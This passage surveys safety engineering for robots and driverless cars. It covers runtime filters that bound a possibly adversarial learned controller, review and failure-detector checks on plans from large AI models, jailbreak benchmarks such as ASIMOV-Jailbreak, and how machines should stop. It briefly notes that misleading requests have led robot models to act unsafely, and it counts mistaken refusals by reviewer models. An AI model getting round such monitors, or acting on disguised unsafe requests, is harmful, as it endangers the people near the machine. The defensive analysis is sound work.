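### Replacing the learned controller

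Developers retrain learned controllers often, and a new safety argument for every version would be slow and expensive. The original Simplex paper (1998) already dealt with upgrading control software on a running system. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (Wan, Xie and colleagues, 2026) works out when a filter makes a new safety argument unnecessary.

In their design, the filter determines the full set of acceptable commands before it considers the learned controller's choice. If every command in the set is safe, it makes no difference which one the controller picks, even if the controller is trying to cause harm. The probability of an accident during the whole run is then at most

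Γ + ε₁ + ε₂ + … + ε_T + η

Γ is the probability that the true situation ever falls outside the range that the filter treats as possible. Each ε is the probability that, at one step, the filter accepts a command that is unsafe in at least one situation in that range. If a fixed, deterministic calculation enforces the limits, every ε is zero. η is the probability that the engineers' proof about the machine and its fallback does not hold. The formula does not depend on the learned controller, so a new version of the controller leaves the bound unchanged.

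The result depends on several conditions:

- Every command goes through the filter, and the learned controller has no other route to the motors.
- The learned controller cannot enlarge the set of acceptable commands, for instance by reporting high confidence.
- Engineers have verified the fallback, and it remains available after every accepted command.
- The error limits on the filter's estimate of the situation hold whatever the learned controller does.
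- A single filter guards the whole route to the motors.

The paper is a theoretical preprint marked "Draft v0.5" and contains no experiments. Its proof is short, and most of the practical difficulty is in meeting the conditions.

Many systems test proposals one at a time instead, which can break the guarantee. Suppose a test wrongly accepts 5% of unsafe commands, and the controller tries again after each rejection. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one unsafe command gets through is 40% after ten unsafe proposals and 92% after 50. The filter for the bag of sweets is similar, because it scores thousands of candidates with a network that can be wrong. Similar movements probably produce similar errors, which would limit the effect, but a 5% error rate on single tests would still be a poor guide to how often the whole filter fails.

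Wan and colleagues also prove a limit that applies to the wet floor. If the robot's sensors cannot distinguish a wet floor from a dry one, a filter that allows an unsafe fast approach on a wet floor at most 1% of the time must also refuse that approach on a dry floor, where it is safe, at least 99% of the time. This holds for any algorithm the filter uses, so the company has to keep the robot off wet floors, accept wet-floor speeds everywhere or buy a sensor that detects water.

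Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Improves the Robot?*, are more cautious about updates and want engineers to reassess the policy, the processing of sensor data, the command interface, the monitor and the backup controller together. The two positions can be reconciled by looking at what the filter depends on. If a new model also changes the image processing the filter relies on, the filter has changed, and Wan and colleagues' result no longer covers it. The case for leaving the safety argument unchanged is much stronger when the filter has its own sensors and software.

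Even then, the result covers only safety. A new controller that often proposes unacceptable commands will trigger the fallback more often and may get little work done, so the success rates in the table above apply only to the policies the teams tested.

### Conflicting limits, hidden obstacles and other robots

An optimisation with several conditions may have no solution. If the pallet ahead requires the warehouse robot to brake at 1.5 m/s² or more, and a vehicle close behind requires it to brake at 1 m/s² or less, no command satisfies both. In simulations of a humanoid on uneven ground, Muraccioli and colleagues found no solution about 5% of the time with one version of their filter and 11% with the other. They tried two fallbacks: damping the joints, and returning control to the learned policy with a cap on torque. There was no significant difference in how long the humanoid kept going,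 and neither fallback keeps the formal guarantee. They suggest ranking the limits, so that the filter breaks a speed limit before it allows a collision. Engineers should settle that order before deployment, since the filter will otherwise have no set rule for which limit to break when several things go wrong at once. The fallback may also be unsafe, particularly for a machine that can fall over.

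A filter can also leave a robot stuck. If the learned controller keeps issuing a command to drive forward and the filter keeps cancelling it, the robot may stop in front of a pallet that it could have driven round. As with a false stop, somebody then has to come and move it. *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs Introduce Undesirable Asymptotically Stable Equilibria* (2020) identifies such unwanted resting points as a product of the method itself.

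The guarantee can also fail when an obstacle is hidden, because it applies only if the machine starts in a safe state. If the pallet in the example comes into view at 0.8 m, h is already −0.2 m, and the filter commands braking of 2.2 m/s², but the brakes can deliver only 2 m/s². The robot hits the pallet at 0.9 m/s on a dry floor. If the sensors miss a person altogether, the filter's calculation leaves that person out. The zero violations reported by Römer and colleagues depend on the assumptions that the positions of people and objects are known to within a fixed error and that their maximum speeds are known.

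When several robots share a space, whether a filter keeps them safe depends on what it assumes about the other robots. For example, two warehouse robots might be 1.5 m apart and driving towards each other at 2 m/s, with each needing 1 m to stop. If each filter treats the other robot as stationary, it calculates that it has 0.5 m to spare, but the robots need 2 m between them and collide. If each filter assumes that the other robot will brake, a gap of 2 m is just enough. If it must assume that the other robot keeps coming, it needs 3 m, which takes up more of the aisle. The shorter distance is safe only while every robot in the fleet has a working filter and the same braking ability. Mehmood and colleagues proved that their run-time checks can coordinate a group of robots safely, but a warehouse with machines from several makers may have no common check. Wan and colleagues do not cover several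 filters guarding separate routes to the motors, and they note that this case would need a new analysis.

Other hazards have no natural distance to measure. The filter for the bag of sweets handles one of them, but it needed labelled examples of that failure. *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) lets the user specify the forbidden outcome with a photograph while the robot is in use. A person remotely controlled an arm to sweep chocolates across a table, and the filter stepped in when the scene came to resemble the photograph. With a different photograph, the same arm could keep one part of the table clear in one job and collect chocolates there in the next.

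The filter works only for outcomes similar to those in its training images. In a simulated driving test, the car entered the forbidden area in 7.6% of the runs that began where it could have avoided doing so, compared with 1.2% for a learned filter that had access to the car's exact position. A photograph can show where chocolates must not go, but it is poorly suited to expressing a rule against leaving a knife within a child's reach, which depends on what the objects are as well as where they are.

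## Checking the plans of robots driven by large AI models

A motion filter can keep a robot within its position and speed limits, and the knife it is carrying clear of everyone, as it crosses a workshop, but the robot may still hand the knife over blade first. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026) classes such problems under semantic safety, which covers hazardous instructions, goals that the robot matches to the wrong object, actions it wrongly treats as possible, and constraints it leaves out.

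Suppose someone tells a factory humanoid to put a heavy box on a rickety shelf. The request sounds harmless, but the danger depends on the box's weight and the shelf's strength, and a camera may show neither. Gao and colleagues point out that an image can show an object's shape but leave its mass uncertain, while a small push can reveal how the object responds to force.

How the robot divides its work determines where a check can catch such a hazard. In Google DeepMind's system, described in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026), a reasoning model reads the request, monitors the video feed and plans the steps, and it calls a separate vision-language-action model to carry out each movement. Five kinds of check fit into this system.

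| Check | What goes in | What comes out | How often it runs | On an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screening the instruction | The request, often with a camera image | Accept or refuse | Once per request | The robot does not start |
| Written rules | Rules at the start of the model's prompt | A plan that should follow the rules | Whenever the model plans | No separate alarm; the model refuses or changes the plan |
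| Plan review by a second model | The next step and the scene | Allow, refuse or ask a person | Before each step | The step never reaches the vision-language-action model |
| Ranking of candidate actions | Several short movements | Predicted risk and progress for each | Every time the robot replans | The robot uses another candidate or stops |
| Failure detector | Internal features of the vision-language-action model | One failure score | At every time step | The robot stops, backtracks or asks for help |

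### How the checks work

Screening the instruction causes little disruption because it happens before the robot moves. It can stop a request that is dangerous in itself, but a harmless-sounding one such as "put the box on the shelf" would pass even if carrying it out were dangerous. People can also use misleading requests to get large models to act unsafely, and *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) notes that researchers have demonstrated this on commercial robots.

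The same paper studies a "constitution" of rules that developers write in ordinary language and put at the start of the model's prompt. Some rules are general, such as handing over sharp tools handle first, and others are specific to one machine. A test rule in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) limits a robot to 10 kg per arm, requires both arms for objects between 10 and 20 kg, and prohibits lifting anything heavier. Such rules are easy to change, but nothing ensures that the model's output will comply with them.

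A reviewing model can reject a step after the planner has proposed it. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) introduces ASIMOV-Agentic, a benchmark for such checks that tests whether the reasoning model refuses unsafe tool calls, predicts whether a task is possible and asks for human help when it is uncertain. *LEASH* (2026) adds three gates to a robot's planner, all using the same safety policy as the planner. This keeps the rules consistent, but no gate checks for a hazard that the policy omits.

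Like any series of checks, this one is weaker when the models make the same mistakes. Suppose the reviewer normally misses 10% of unsafe plans. Suppose also that 40 out of 100 unsafe plans result from misjudging a weight in an image, and that the reviewer makes the same mistake in 80% of those. It would approve 32 of the 40 and 6 of the other 60, so 38 unsafe plans would pass instead of 10. Weighing the box with the arm's force sensors before lifting it high would probably help more than adding a third model.

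Ranking moves the check closer to the motion. In the design of Zhong, Liu and Wang (2026), in *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots*, each cycle runs as follows:

1. A vision-language-action model, a conventional planner and a library of standard skills propose 8 or 16 short movements between them.
2. A world model, which is a network that predicts how a scene will change, estimates the result of each movement 0.5, 1 and 2 s ahead.
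3. Further networks turn each prediction into probabilities of colliding, getting stuck and failing, plus the expected progress and a measure of uncertainty.
4. A formula ranks the movements by these figures.
5. A shield, which is a fixed calculation written for that type of robot, removes every movement that breaks a limit.
6. The robot carries out the first part of the best remaining movement and begins again.

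The prediction network can serve many robots, but each type of robot needs its own shield because stopping distance, footprint and joint limits differ. The learned parts can only choose among movements that the shield accepts, the same principle as in Wan and colleagues' filter. If the shield rejects every movement, the robot tries four fallbacks in order: braking to a stop, reversing to the last point where it had an acceptable movement, generating more candidates, and asking a person to take over remotely.

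Zhong and colleagues exclude hazards that the shield's model of the robot doesn't cover, and a blade-first handover is one. They also exclude payloads missing from the model, so the heavy box could invalidate the braking calculation.

The failure detector in *SAFE* (2025) uses a vision-language-action model's internal features, which are the numbers the model computes between receiving an image and producing a movement. *SAFE* found that these numbers indicate whether a task is succeeding, and that they do so in a similar way across tasks. A small detector trained on successful and failed runs of some tasks can therefore score runs of other tasks.

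*SAFECAST* (2026), which builds on *SAFE*, explains that the alarm threshold varies over the course of a task and that engineers set it with conformal prediction, a statistical method based on recorded runs. They first choose a tolerated error rate α. If all the recorded runs are successes, at most a share α of future successful runs should trigger a false alarm, provided that those runs resemble the recorded ones. The method does not limit the share of failures that the detector misses.

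The ranking and the detector both mainly predict whether the robot will fail at its task. A robot that hands someone a knife blade-first may have completed its task, so neither check will necessarily raise an alarm unless somebody labelled such handovers as failures in the training data.

### Results on text, images and video

Google DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmarks mostly test models on questions about scenes, without a moving robot. The company released the original version in March 2025 and scored models by "alignment", which *Gemini Robotics* (2025) defines as the share of yes-or-no answers that match human judgements. Automatically amending one model-generated constitution raised alignment from 68.7% to 80.6%, which still left nearly one answer in five that didn't match human judgements.

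Jindal and colleagues built ASIMOV-2.0 from US hospital injury reports and industrial safety standards. They used AI models to turn these into written scenarios, images and short videos, and human raters supplied the correct answers. The results below are for leading models of September 2025.

| Test | Material | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Name the likely injury | 319 written scenarios | 92.3% correct on average |
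| Predict whether an action raises or lowers the risk | The same scenarios | 74% correct for the top models |
| Judge how severe the risk is after the action | The same scenarios | 66% correct for the top models |
| Point only to objects that the robot's limits allow | 164 images | 38.6% to 75% of answers broke a limit |
| Find the last moment to prevent the injury | 287 videos | Within 0.5 s in 56% of videos for Gemini 2.5 Pro |

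The models were better at naming a hazard than at predicting how an action would affect it. They also did worse on video than on text, by 40% for GPT-5 and 27% for Claude Opus 4.1. Every image contained at least one forbidden object, so the high violation rates on images do not show how often a robot would break a limit in ordinary work. The models are more than a year old, and Jindal and colleagues found that longer reasoning and extra training improved the results.

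Timing remains a weakness for any check that must trigger a stop. Gemini 2.5 Pro's estimate of the last safe moment was off by 0.75 s on average. In a different test, the newer Gemini Robotics ER 2 located key events, such as the moment to stop pouring coffee, with an average error of 0.96 s, according to Hansen and Xu. A person walks 1.2 m in 0.75 s and 1.5 m in 0.96 s, and the model also takes time to run. Gemini Robotics ER 2 sorted video frames into five levels of task progress with 57.4% accuracy, so a supervisor cannot rely on it alone to track a job's progress.

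Google DeepMind's newest test, ASIMOV-Jailbreak, dates from November 2026 and measures how well models resist disguised unsafe requests. Press reports disagree on the company's results. Infobae's *Google prueba robot humanoide en fábricas de Mercedes-Benz* (2026) gives scores of 99.5% for Gemini 4 Argon, the model that oversees the robot's decisions, and 82% for ER 2. UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils Gemini Robotics 2.5 for robots* gives 98.8% and 73.5%, and puts the number of requests at 1,500. With that many requests, Argon's two scores would mean about 8 or 18 unsafe responses. According to Infobae, nobody outside the company has verified the figures.

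### Results in simulation

Zhong and colleagues tested their framework on LIBERO-Long, a simulated set of multi-step tasks. Across 600 runs, the ranking and shield together succeeded 7 percentage points more often than the shield alone. They also succeeded 3 points more often than ranking alone, but that difference was not statistically significant.

The predictor missed 14% of collisions, down from 21%. The paper gives this comparison "at matched recall", which is hard to interpret because recall normally means the share of collisions caught and should rise when misses fall. A separate change to the training cut the average gap between predicted and actual risk by a factor of 3.5. All three researchers work for a robotics company. They timed the software on robot computers but ran the tasks only in simulation. Even if the result carries over to hardware, a predictor that misses 14% of collisions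 cannot replace the shield.

### Results on real robots

*SAFE* tested its detector on three vision-language-action models, OpenVLA, π0 and π0-FAST, in simulation and on real robots. The tests used tasks the detector had not been trained on, and the paper reports that the detector achieved a better trade-off between accuracy and detection time than the alternatives it was compared with.

Hansen and Xu report that ER 2 stops a humanoid when a person is nearby and restarts it automatically once the area is clear. The restart deserves as much testing as the stop. OSHA's dirty-reflector accident happened on a restart, and a model that overlooks someone crouching behind a pallet could cause a similar accident.

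*Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) announced the company's newest vision-language-action model in November. According to Infobae, a new method reviews the robot's reasoning while it acts, and safe task completion rose by 33% near obstacles and by 43% near people. Infobae does not give the starting rates or say whether the evaluations used real robots. If 43% is a relative increase, the earlier rate was at most 70%, since a higher starting rate would put the new one above 100%. If it means percentage points, the earlier rate was at most 57%. Either way, the robot had previously failed to complete at least 30% of the tasks near people safely, though some of those failures may only have been unfinished tasks.

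The same model controlled an Apollo 2 humanoid on working production lines at two Mercedes-Benz plants, where it sorted metal brackets into trays with 96% success. This figure measures productivity, not how many of the failures were dangerous.

### Running the checks in a particular building

Large models often run outside the robot. UA.News reports that Gemini Robotics 2.5 runs on cloud servers. Any check inside it would then depend on the network connection. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026) describes a smaller model that runs locally, but a smaller model may be worse at judging danger. In tests by Jindal and colleagues, GPT-5-mini scored 20% lower than GPT-5 at naming the likely injury and 19% lower at recognising severe risks. GPT-5-nano, which is smaller still, scored only 5% lower than GPT-5 on the injury question but 17% lower on severe risks. Buyers need to test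 the version that will run on the robot.

Zhong and colleagues limit the computing load by fixing it in advance. Each cycle needs one pass through the image network and one prediction per candidate. An earlier world model, V-JEPA 2-AC, took 16 seconds to plan each action.

Once a check runs fast enough, someone has to choose how sensitive it should be. Suppose a humanoid attempts 1,000 picks a day with 96% success, and a failure detector with a false-alarm rate (α) of 5% catches 80% of failures. Each day it would raise 48 false alarms and 32 correct ones, and miss 8 failures. Setting α at 1% would cut the false alarms to about 10, but the detector would miss more failures.

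The share of refusals that are mistaken is higher when hazards are rare. If one plan in 1,000 is dangerous, and a reviewing model catches 95% of dangerous plans and wrongly refuses 1% of safe ones, more than nine in ten refusals are mistakes. People who see so many mistaken refusals may start to override them without checking.

These rates can also change when the robot moves to another site, because different lighting, camera positions or boxes can raise or lower the detector's scores. Higher scores cause false alarms, which staff will notice. Lower scores are more dangerous because the detector misses failures and staff have no alarm to investigate. *SAFECAST* addresses detection under such changes, and engineers can also recalibrate on site. Conformal prediction needs at least 1/α − 1 successful runs to set a false-alarm limit of α, which means 19 runs for 5%, 99 for 1% and 999 for 0.1%.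 Even then, the limit applies only while conditions stay similar. Kim and colleagues describe intervention based on a model's uncertainty as immature.

### Certifying a judgement made in language

Roboticists who were asked in 2009 about building Isaac Asimov's fictional laws into robots objected that the laws "are in English" (*Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*). Large models can now act on English rules, but an assessor still has to work out what the rules require. The rule "Do not put a heavy object on an unstable shelf" does not define "heavy" or "unstable", so nobody can list and check every borderline case.

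Benchmarks avoid part of this difficulty. Jindal and colleagues discarded scenarios on which their raters disagreed too much. This makes the scores more reliable but removes the cases that an inspector would find hardest to settle.

Kim and colleagues distinguish formal guarantees from statistical and empirical evidence, and the checks differ in which of these they provide. A shield can offer a formal guarantee within its assumptions, a conformal threshold offers a statistical limit on false alarms, and an ASIMOV score is empirical evidence about the scenes in the test. *ARC* (2026), which proposes a governance scheme for robots, calls ASIMOV-Agentic necessary but insufficient, because passing it neither certifies a whole system nor determines what a particular robot may do at a particular site.

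Parada describes ER 2's ability to stop when someone comes too close as a key requirement of safety standards for collaborative robots. But Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), the model card published the same day, tells users not to use the robotics models for safety-critical work. The company's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* says the model's detection of people is "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". A factory that buys a robot driven by ER 2 therefore still needs a safety-rated scanner or an equivalent.

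*Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) describes a layered design in which the AI can trigger lower-level safety systems such as collision avoidance. This design is safest when the language-based check can only restrict the robot. It can then cancel a step or lower the arm's speed, but not mute the scanner or raise a speed limit. A mistaken refusal delays the work, and a missed hazard leaves the other safeguards as they were, provided that nobody at the factory has relaxed them because they trust the AI.

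## When stopping the machine is not safe

A false alarm only wastes time if the machine can safely stop where it is. Often it can't, such as when a robot arm is holding a casting above somebody's workbench or a taxi is in the middle lane of a ring road. In these cases, engineers have to decide how the machine should stop and whether it should do something else first.

### Kinds of stop

IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, distinguishes three stop categories:

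- Category 0 removes power from the motors at once. On most robot arms, spring-loaded brakes then clamp the joints.
- Category 1 uses the motors to bring the machine to rest under control, then removes the power.
- Category 2 also stops the machine under control, but keeps the power on so that the motors hold it in position.

An emergency stop must be category 0 or 1. Category 0 depends on the fewest parts, so it is the natural choice when the drives or their software may be at fault, but the arm can swing off its planned path while the brakes engage. Category 2 lets work resume quickly, but if a drive fails during the pause, the arm can move while someone is leaning over it. The EU machinery regulation therefore requires the control system to monitor this kind of stop.

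Cutting the power can also release whatever the machine is holding. If a vacuum gripper lets go of a 10 kg casting 1.5 m above the floor, the casting lands 0.55 s later at 5.4 m/s. The EU regulation prohibits a machine from dropping a held piece when its power fails. Designers can meet this requirement with grippers held closed by springs, or with valves that trap the vacuum. Trapped vacuum leaks, however, so someone has to get the casting down before the suction runs out. If the arm has pinned a person, its brakes create a similar problem by holding it against the person until someone releases it.

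For vehicles, the equivalent of these categories is the minimal risk condition, which SAE J3016, the car industry's vocabulary for automated driving, defines as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash. Despite the name, the remaining risk need not be the lowest possible, as Koopman (2024) points out in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, wants the definition to include a minimum standard. In his view, a car that pauses in a live lane to wait for remote help, where a human driver would not pause, arguably belongs in level 3 of the SAE scale. Level 3 systems rely on a person to take over, while level 4 systems must reach a minimal risk condition by themselves.

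### The car that pulled over

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a driverless taxi operated by Cruise was crossing a San Francisco junction beside a human-driven Nissan. The Nissan hit a pedestrian and threw her into the taxi's path. Koopman reconstructs what followed from investigation reports that Cruise commissioned.

| Seconds from the taxi's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the pedestrian |
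| −0.78 | She enters the taxi's lane; braking now would avoid contact |
| −0.3 | The taxi's software correctly classifies her as a pedestrian for the last time |
| 0 | The taxi hits her at 18.6 mph, and its software records a side impact |
| 0.23 | The left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | The taxi comes to a stop |
| 1.83 | It sets off again to pull over, dragging her |
| Within 5 | Remote staff connect and see the manoeuvre in progress |
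| 5.8 | Wheel slip triggers a fault mode that gradually stops the taxi |
| 8.8 | The taxi comes to rest after dragging her about 20 feet (6 m) |

According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the software would make the taxi either pull over or stay put after a collision, depending on who was involved, where the impact was and how severe it seemed. The software registered a side impact, so the taxi pulled over. An engineering analysis summarised by Cruise also found a map error in which the software did not recognise that the taxi was already in the outermost lane. Because the taxi was already there, pulling over could achieve very little.

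Koopman notes that the investigators found no hardware or software failure. The taxi's body hid much of the pedestrian from its laser sensors, but a side camera showed her lower legs throughout. The software briefly detected the legs but did not identify or track them. If the wheel had not slipped, the taxi might have continued for up to 100 feet.

Koopman suspects that criticism of earlier Cruise cars for getting stuck and blocking traffic encouraged a design that moved off so quickly. He argues that a car should wait briefly for remote staff after a collision, even if this holds up traffic. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after the crash, partly because officials said the company had not shown them the dragging (Los Angeles Times, *California DMV pulls permits for Cruise’s driverless cars over safety concerns*).

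Cruise recalled the software on 950 vehicles and said that the updated version would have kept the car still. It estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. At that rate, there would be between two and 20 such collisions over the 200 million miles that Waymo has now driven without a human driver.

### The cars that stayed put

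Waiting can be dangerous. Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) reported that when a power cut darkened traffic signals across the city on 20 December 2025, Waymo cars stopped in the street with their hazard lights flashing. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask remote staff to confirm. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and the requests arrived faster than staff could answer them.

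Waymo then paused the service, told its cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to their depots in waves. It has since begun giving the cars information about regional power cuts so that they can cross junctions more decisively when the traffic lights are out. That addresses this cause, but Smith points to a wider problem. Some of the stopped taxis were blocking others, so somebody had to free them in the right order, which is difficult if each car's fallback doesn't account for the other cars.

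In Wuhan, a single fault stopped more than 100 robotaxis, starting at 8:57 p.m. on 31 March 2026. The cars were run by Apollo Go, the service of the Chinese technology company Baidu. Some stopped in the middle lanes of ring roads with traffic passing on both sides, according to The Next Web's *More than 100 Baidu robotaxis froze mid-traffic in Wuhan* (2026). Passengers were stuck for up to two hours, Gioino (2026) reports in Fortune. Police reported no injuries, but Wang (2026), in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, mentions videos of other vehicles running into the stationary taxis.

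The police blamed a suspected system failure, and Caixin Global (2026) reports that the failure triggered safety stops. If so, each car may have done what its designers intended. A stop in a live lane can look acceptable in a safety analysis of one car because it is rare and brief, but that analysis is wrong for a fleet whose cars share a server or software.

Suppose each of 1,000 taxis gets stuck once every 1,000 hours, and a crew needs half an hour to clear each one. On average one taxi gets stuck every hour, so one crew can usually keep up. If a shared fault strands 100 taxis at once, that crew needs 50 hours. Clearing them all within two hours would take 25 crews.

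### Stopping in front of a fire engine

A stationary taxi usually only annoys other drivers, but it can cause harm at the scene of a fire. The Los Angeles Times reported that a Cruise car got in the way of a fire engine in August 2023, and that the resulting crash injured the car's passenger. By 2026, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle-safety regulator, had concluded that such interference was a pattern.

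In an 8 July letter to driverless-car developers, NHTSA (2026) described cars that drove into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, or failed to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones. It called this a "functional insufficiency", a term for a system that works as designed but is inadequate for the situation. The agency rejected the idea that emergency scenes are rare edge cases and said it would meet developers by the end of the month to hear their solutions. The letter names no company, but Axios, in *Waymo called on the carpet for emergency scene responses* (2026), interpreted it as aimed at Waymo, which then had driverless operations in 11 US cities.

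The letter gives no count of incidents or rate per mile, so it cannot show whether driverless cars obstruct emergency crews more often than human drivers do. But it does show that neither "stop" nor "keep driving" is a sufficient fallback. A car that has entered a fire scene may need to follow a police officer's gestures and back out along a route that avoids the hoses. California addresses part of this problem by requiring fleets to leave or avoid an area within two minutes of an official electronic message, according to The Legal 500's *California Enacts New Emergency Response Requirements For Autonomous Vehicle Manufacturers* (2026).

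Roadworks pose a similar problem. In November 2026, California's motor vehicle department banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways because they had repeatedly driven into active construction zones, as Land Line's *California to Waymo* (2026) reported. In those cases, the cars should have stopped or turned away.

### A truck on the hard shoulder

A driverless truck that breaks down on a motorway may still be a hazard after it reaches the shoulder, and it has nobody to set out warning devices. US rules require a truck driver to do this within ten minutes. One device goes about 10 feet from the truck and two go about 100 feet away, one in each direction. Near a bend or the crest of a hill, the driver must place a device 100 to 500 feet away, towards whatever blocks the view.

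Aurora, a driverless-truck company, asked to use flashing beacons on the cab instead. The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA), which regulates interstate trucking, refused in December 2024. FreightWaves' *Regulators deny roadside warning exemption for autonomous trucks* reports that one reason was that approaching drivers might see the back of the truck before they saw the beacons at the front. Aurora sued, then dropped the case in 2025 and ran its trucks under temporary waivers.

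FMCSA changed its position in October 2026 and granted a five-year exemption, open to any operator of level 4 trucks that gives notice and meets the conditions. According to The Trucker's *FMCSA clears way for driverless trucks to replace warning triangles* (2026), the beacons must be visible from front and rear and turn on within five minutes, and operators must report crashes within five days. The beacons also need a redundant power supply (Infobae, *Estados Unidos autorizó a los camiones sin conductor a prescindir de los*, 2026).

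Aurora's road record adds little to the case for the beacons. Over three months, 34 trucks covered more than 500,000 miles, but the beacons were on for less than ten hours in total, according to Land Line's *Driverless trucks seek exemption to avoid regulatory roadblock* (2026). No truck crashed while its beacons were on, but at 95% confidence the true rate could still be as high as about one crash every three hours. Studies of other drivers provide better evidence. According to Infobae, they found that motorists began to brake or change lanes further from a truck with beacons than from one with triangles, and passed it more slowly at night.

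The Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association, which represents truckers, objected that the test sites did not cover the full range of roads and weather, according to Land Line's *OOIDA pokes holes in driverless truck exemption request* (2026). Its point about bends is strong. A driver travelling at 65 mph gets about five seconds' more warning from a triangle placed 500 feet before the truck than from the truck itself. A beacon mounted high on the cab may be visible over the crest of a hill, but not round a wooded bend.

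The association also asked what happens if the truck is on its side. FMCSA replied that triangles fall over too, and that it had no data suggesting beacons fail more often, according to Land Line's *FMCSA exemption gives driverless trucks a green light* (2026). That lack of data is not evidence for either device, but the reports that operators must now file should supply some, since Aurora plans to have 30,000 driverless trucks by 2030. If those trucks stop as often as the first 34 did, their beacons will be on for about 35,000 hours a year.

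### Robots that fall over

A two-legged robot stays upright only because its motors keep correcting its balance, so a category 0 stop can make it fall.

As a rough estimate, a robot modelled as a stiff body 1.7 m tall, leaning by five degrees when the power is cut, takes about 1.2 s to reach the floor, and its head lands at about 7 m/s. In the separation formula from the section on reaction time, the fall replaces braking, so the stopping time rises from 0.3 s to 1.2 s and the stopping distance from 0.15 m to 1.7 m. With the other values unchanged, the required separation grows from 1.19 m to about 4.2 m. A real humanoid bends at the knees and hips, which could shorten its reach, but an emergency stop that cuts the power still needs far more room than the same stop on a fixed arm.

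A category 1 stop could avoid the fall by letting the robot crouch or sit before the power goes off, provided that its joints and balance still work. A category 2 stop leaves the robot standing under power, so the safety of people nearby depends on the balancing software. This dependence undermines the usual separation between safety functions and normal control, particularly if the robot learned to balance by trial and error.

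Mint reports that makers have taken different approaches. Neura Robotics says its 80 kg humanoid tries to recover its balance after a fault and, if it can't, collapses in on itself. That collapse has to work in the middle of a fault, and Neura's description includes no test results. Dexmate puts its robots' arms on a wheeled base, which removes most of the risk of falling. The base also holds the battery and electronics, which keeps the weight low.

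The planned standard ISO 25785-1 will address robots of this kind. Carole Franklin of the Association for Advancing Automation, a US trade body, described it at a Seoul conference covered by ZDNet Korea. Experts could not easily agree on what counts as a humanoid, so the standard will cover industrial mobile robots that can fall when their power stops, including two-legged and four-legged robots and wheeled ones that have to balance. The project won approval in May 2025. More than 120 experts from 17 countries are involved, and they aim to publish the standard in about May 2028. Until then, factories that buy humanoids have no dedicated international standard for how the robots should stop, and the most dependable safeguard is a cage like the one around Agility's robots.

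### Exit states for each phase of work

A warehouse robot on four wheels will not fall when it stops, but it can block an escape route. Suppose the fire alarm halts all 50 robots in a building, and each spends 4% of its time in escape routes. On average, two will be blocking a route, and there is only a 13% chance that none will. The robots should clear the routes before they stop, unless people are already so close that moving would be more dangerous.

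Gill-Lakhowal (2026), in *Physical AI Safety*, proposes that factories settle such questions in advance by defining approved exit states. He is concerned about robots that lose their authorisation halfway through an action, for instance because a supervisor cancels the job. Even if the robot is working perfectly and nobody is in danger, an abrupt stop could create a hazard. For an arm that loads castings into a machine tool, a list of exits might look like this:

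| Phase | Risk if the arm freezes | Possible exit state |
|---|---|---|
| Moving with an empty gripper | Little | Stop and remove power |
| Carrying a casting over a walkway | The casting hangs above people | Hold it under power, then lower it onto a stand when the way is clear |
| Casting halfway into the machine's clamp | The casting may tip or jam | Finish the insertion or back out |
| Arm pressing on a person | The person stays pinned | Stop, reduce the force and wait for help |

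Some factories already have parts of such a list. PackML, a standard set of operating states for packaging machines, and ISA-88, a standard for batch production, may define suitable exits, and valves often move to a set position when power fails. Gill-Lakhowal advises engineers to check which phases these cover, record who approved each exit, and measure how quickly a withdrawal of authority reaches the motors.

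He also recommends withdrawing authority at random moments to see whether the robot takes the approved exit. Random tests can miss short phases, so engineers should also test each phase deliberately. For example, if the insertion takes 2 s of a 60 s cycle, 50 random tests have an 18% chance of never interrupting it.

### What a fallback has to know

Having several fallback responses helps only if the machine selects the right one. Cruise's software already had different responses for different collisions, but it selected the wrong one because it had misclassified the collision.

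The cases above show what a fallback needs to detect. Before moving, a car must detect anyone underneath it, and an arm must detect anyone below its load. A robot that backs away from a hazard needs a view behind it, and a car that stays put needs to detect fast traffic approaching from behind. The fallback also has to recognise escape routes, fire hoses and other stopped vehicles. For a humanoid, it has to find a patch of floor where the robot can go down without hitting anyone.

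Each of these makes the backup controller more complicated. Even if the controller needed only a yes-or-no answer about what is underneath, behind and around the machine, the four phases in the table would give 32 combinations to test, compared with one for a plain brake. The controller would also get those answers largely from the cameras, maps and object recognition whose failure may have triggered the fallback.

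The more dangerous it is to stay put, the less certain the machine needs to be that moving is safe. Suppose that a car that waits ten seconds on a city street has a 1 in 100,000 chance of a serious rear-end collision, and that such a collision would be as bad as driving over someone. The car should then move off at once only if the chance that somebody is under it is below 1 in 100,000. No current software could be that sure just after hitting an unidentified object. In an unlit motorway lane, where a long wait might carry a 1 in 100 chance of such a collision, the car could reasonably move despite some doubt.

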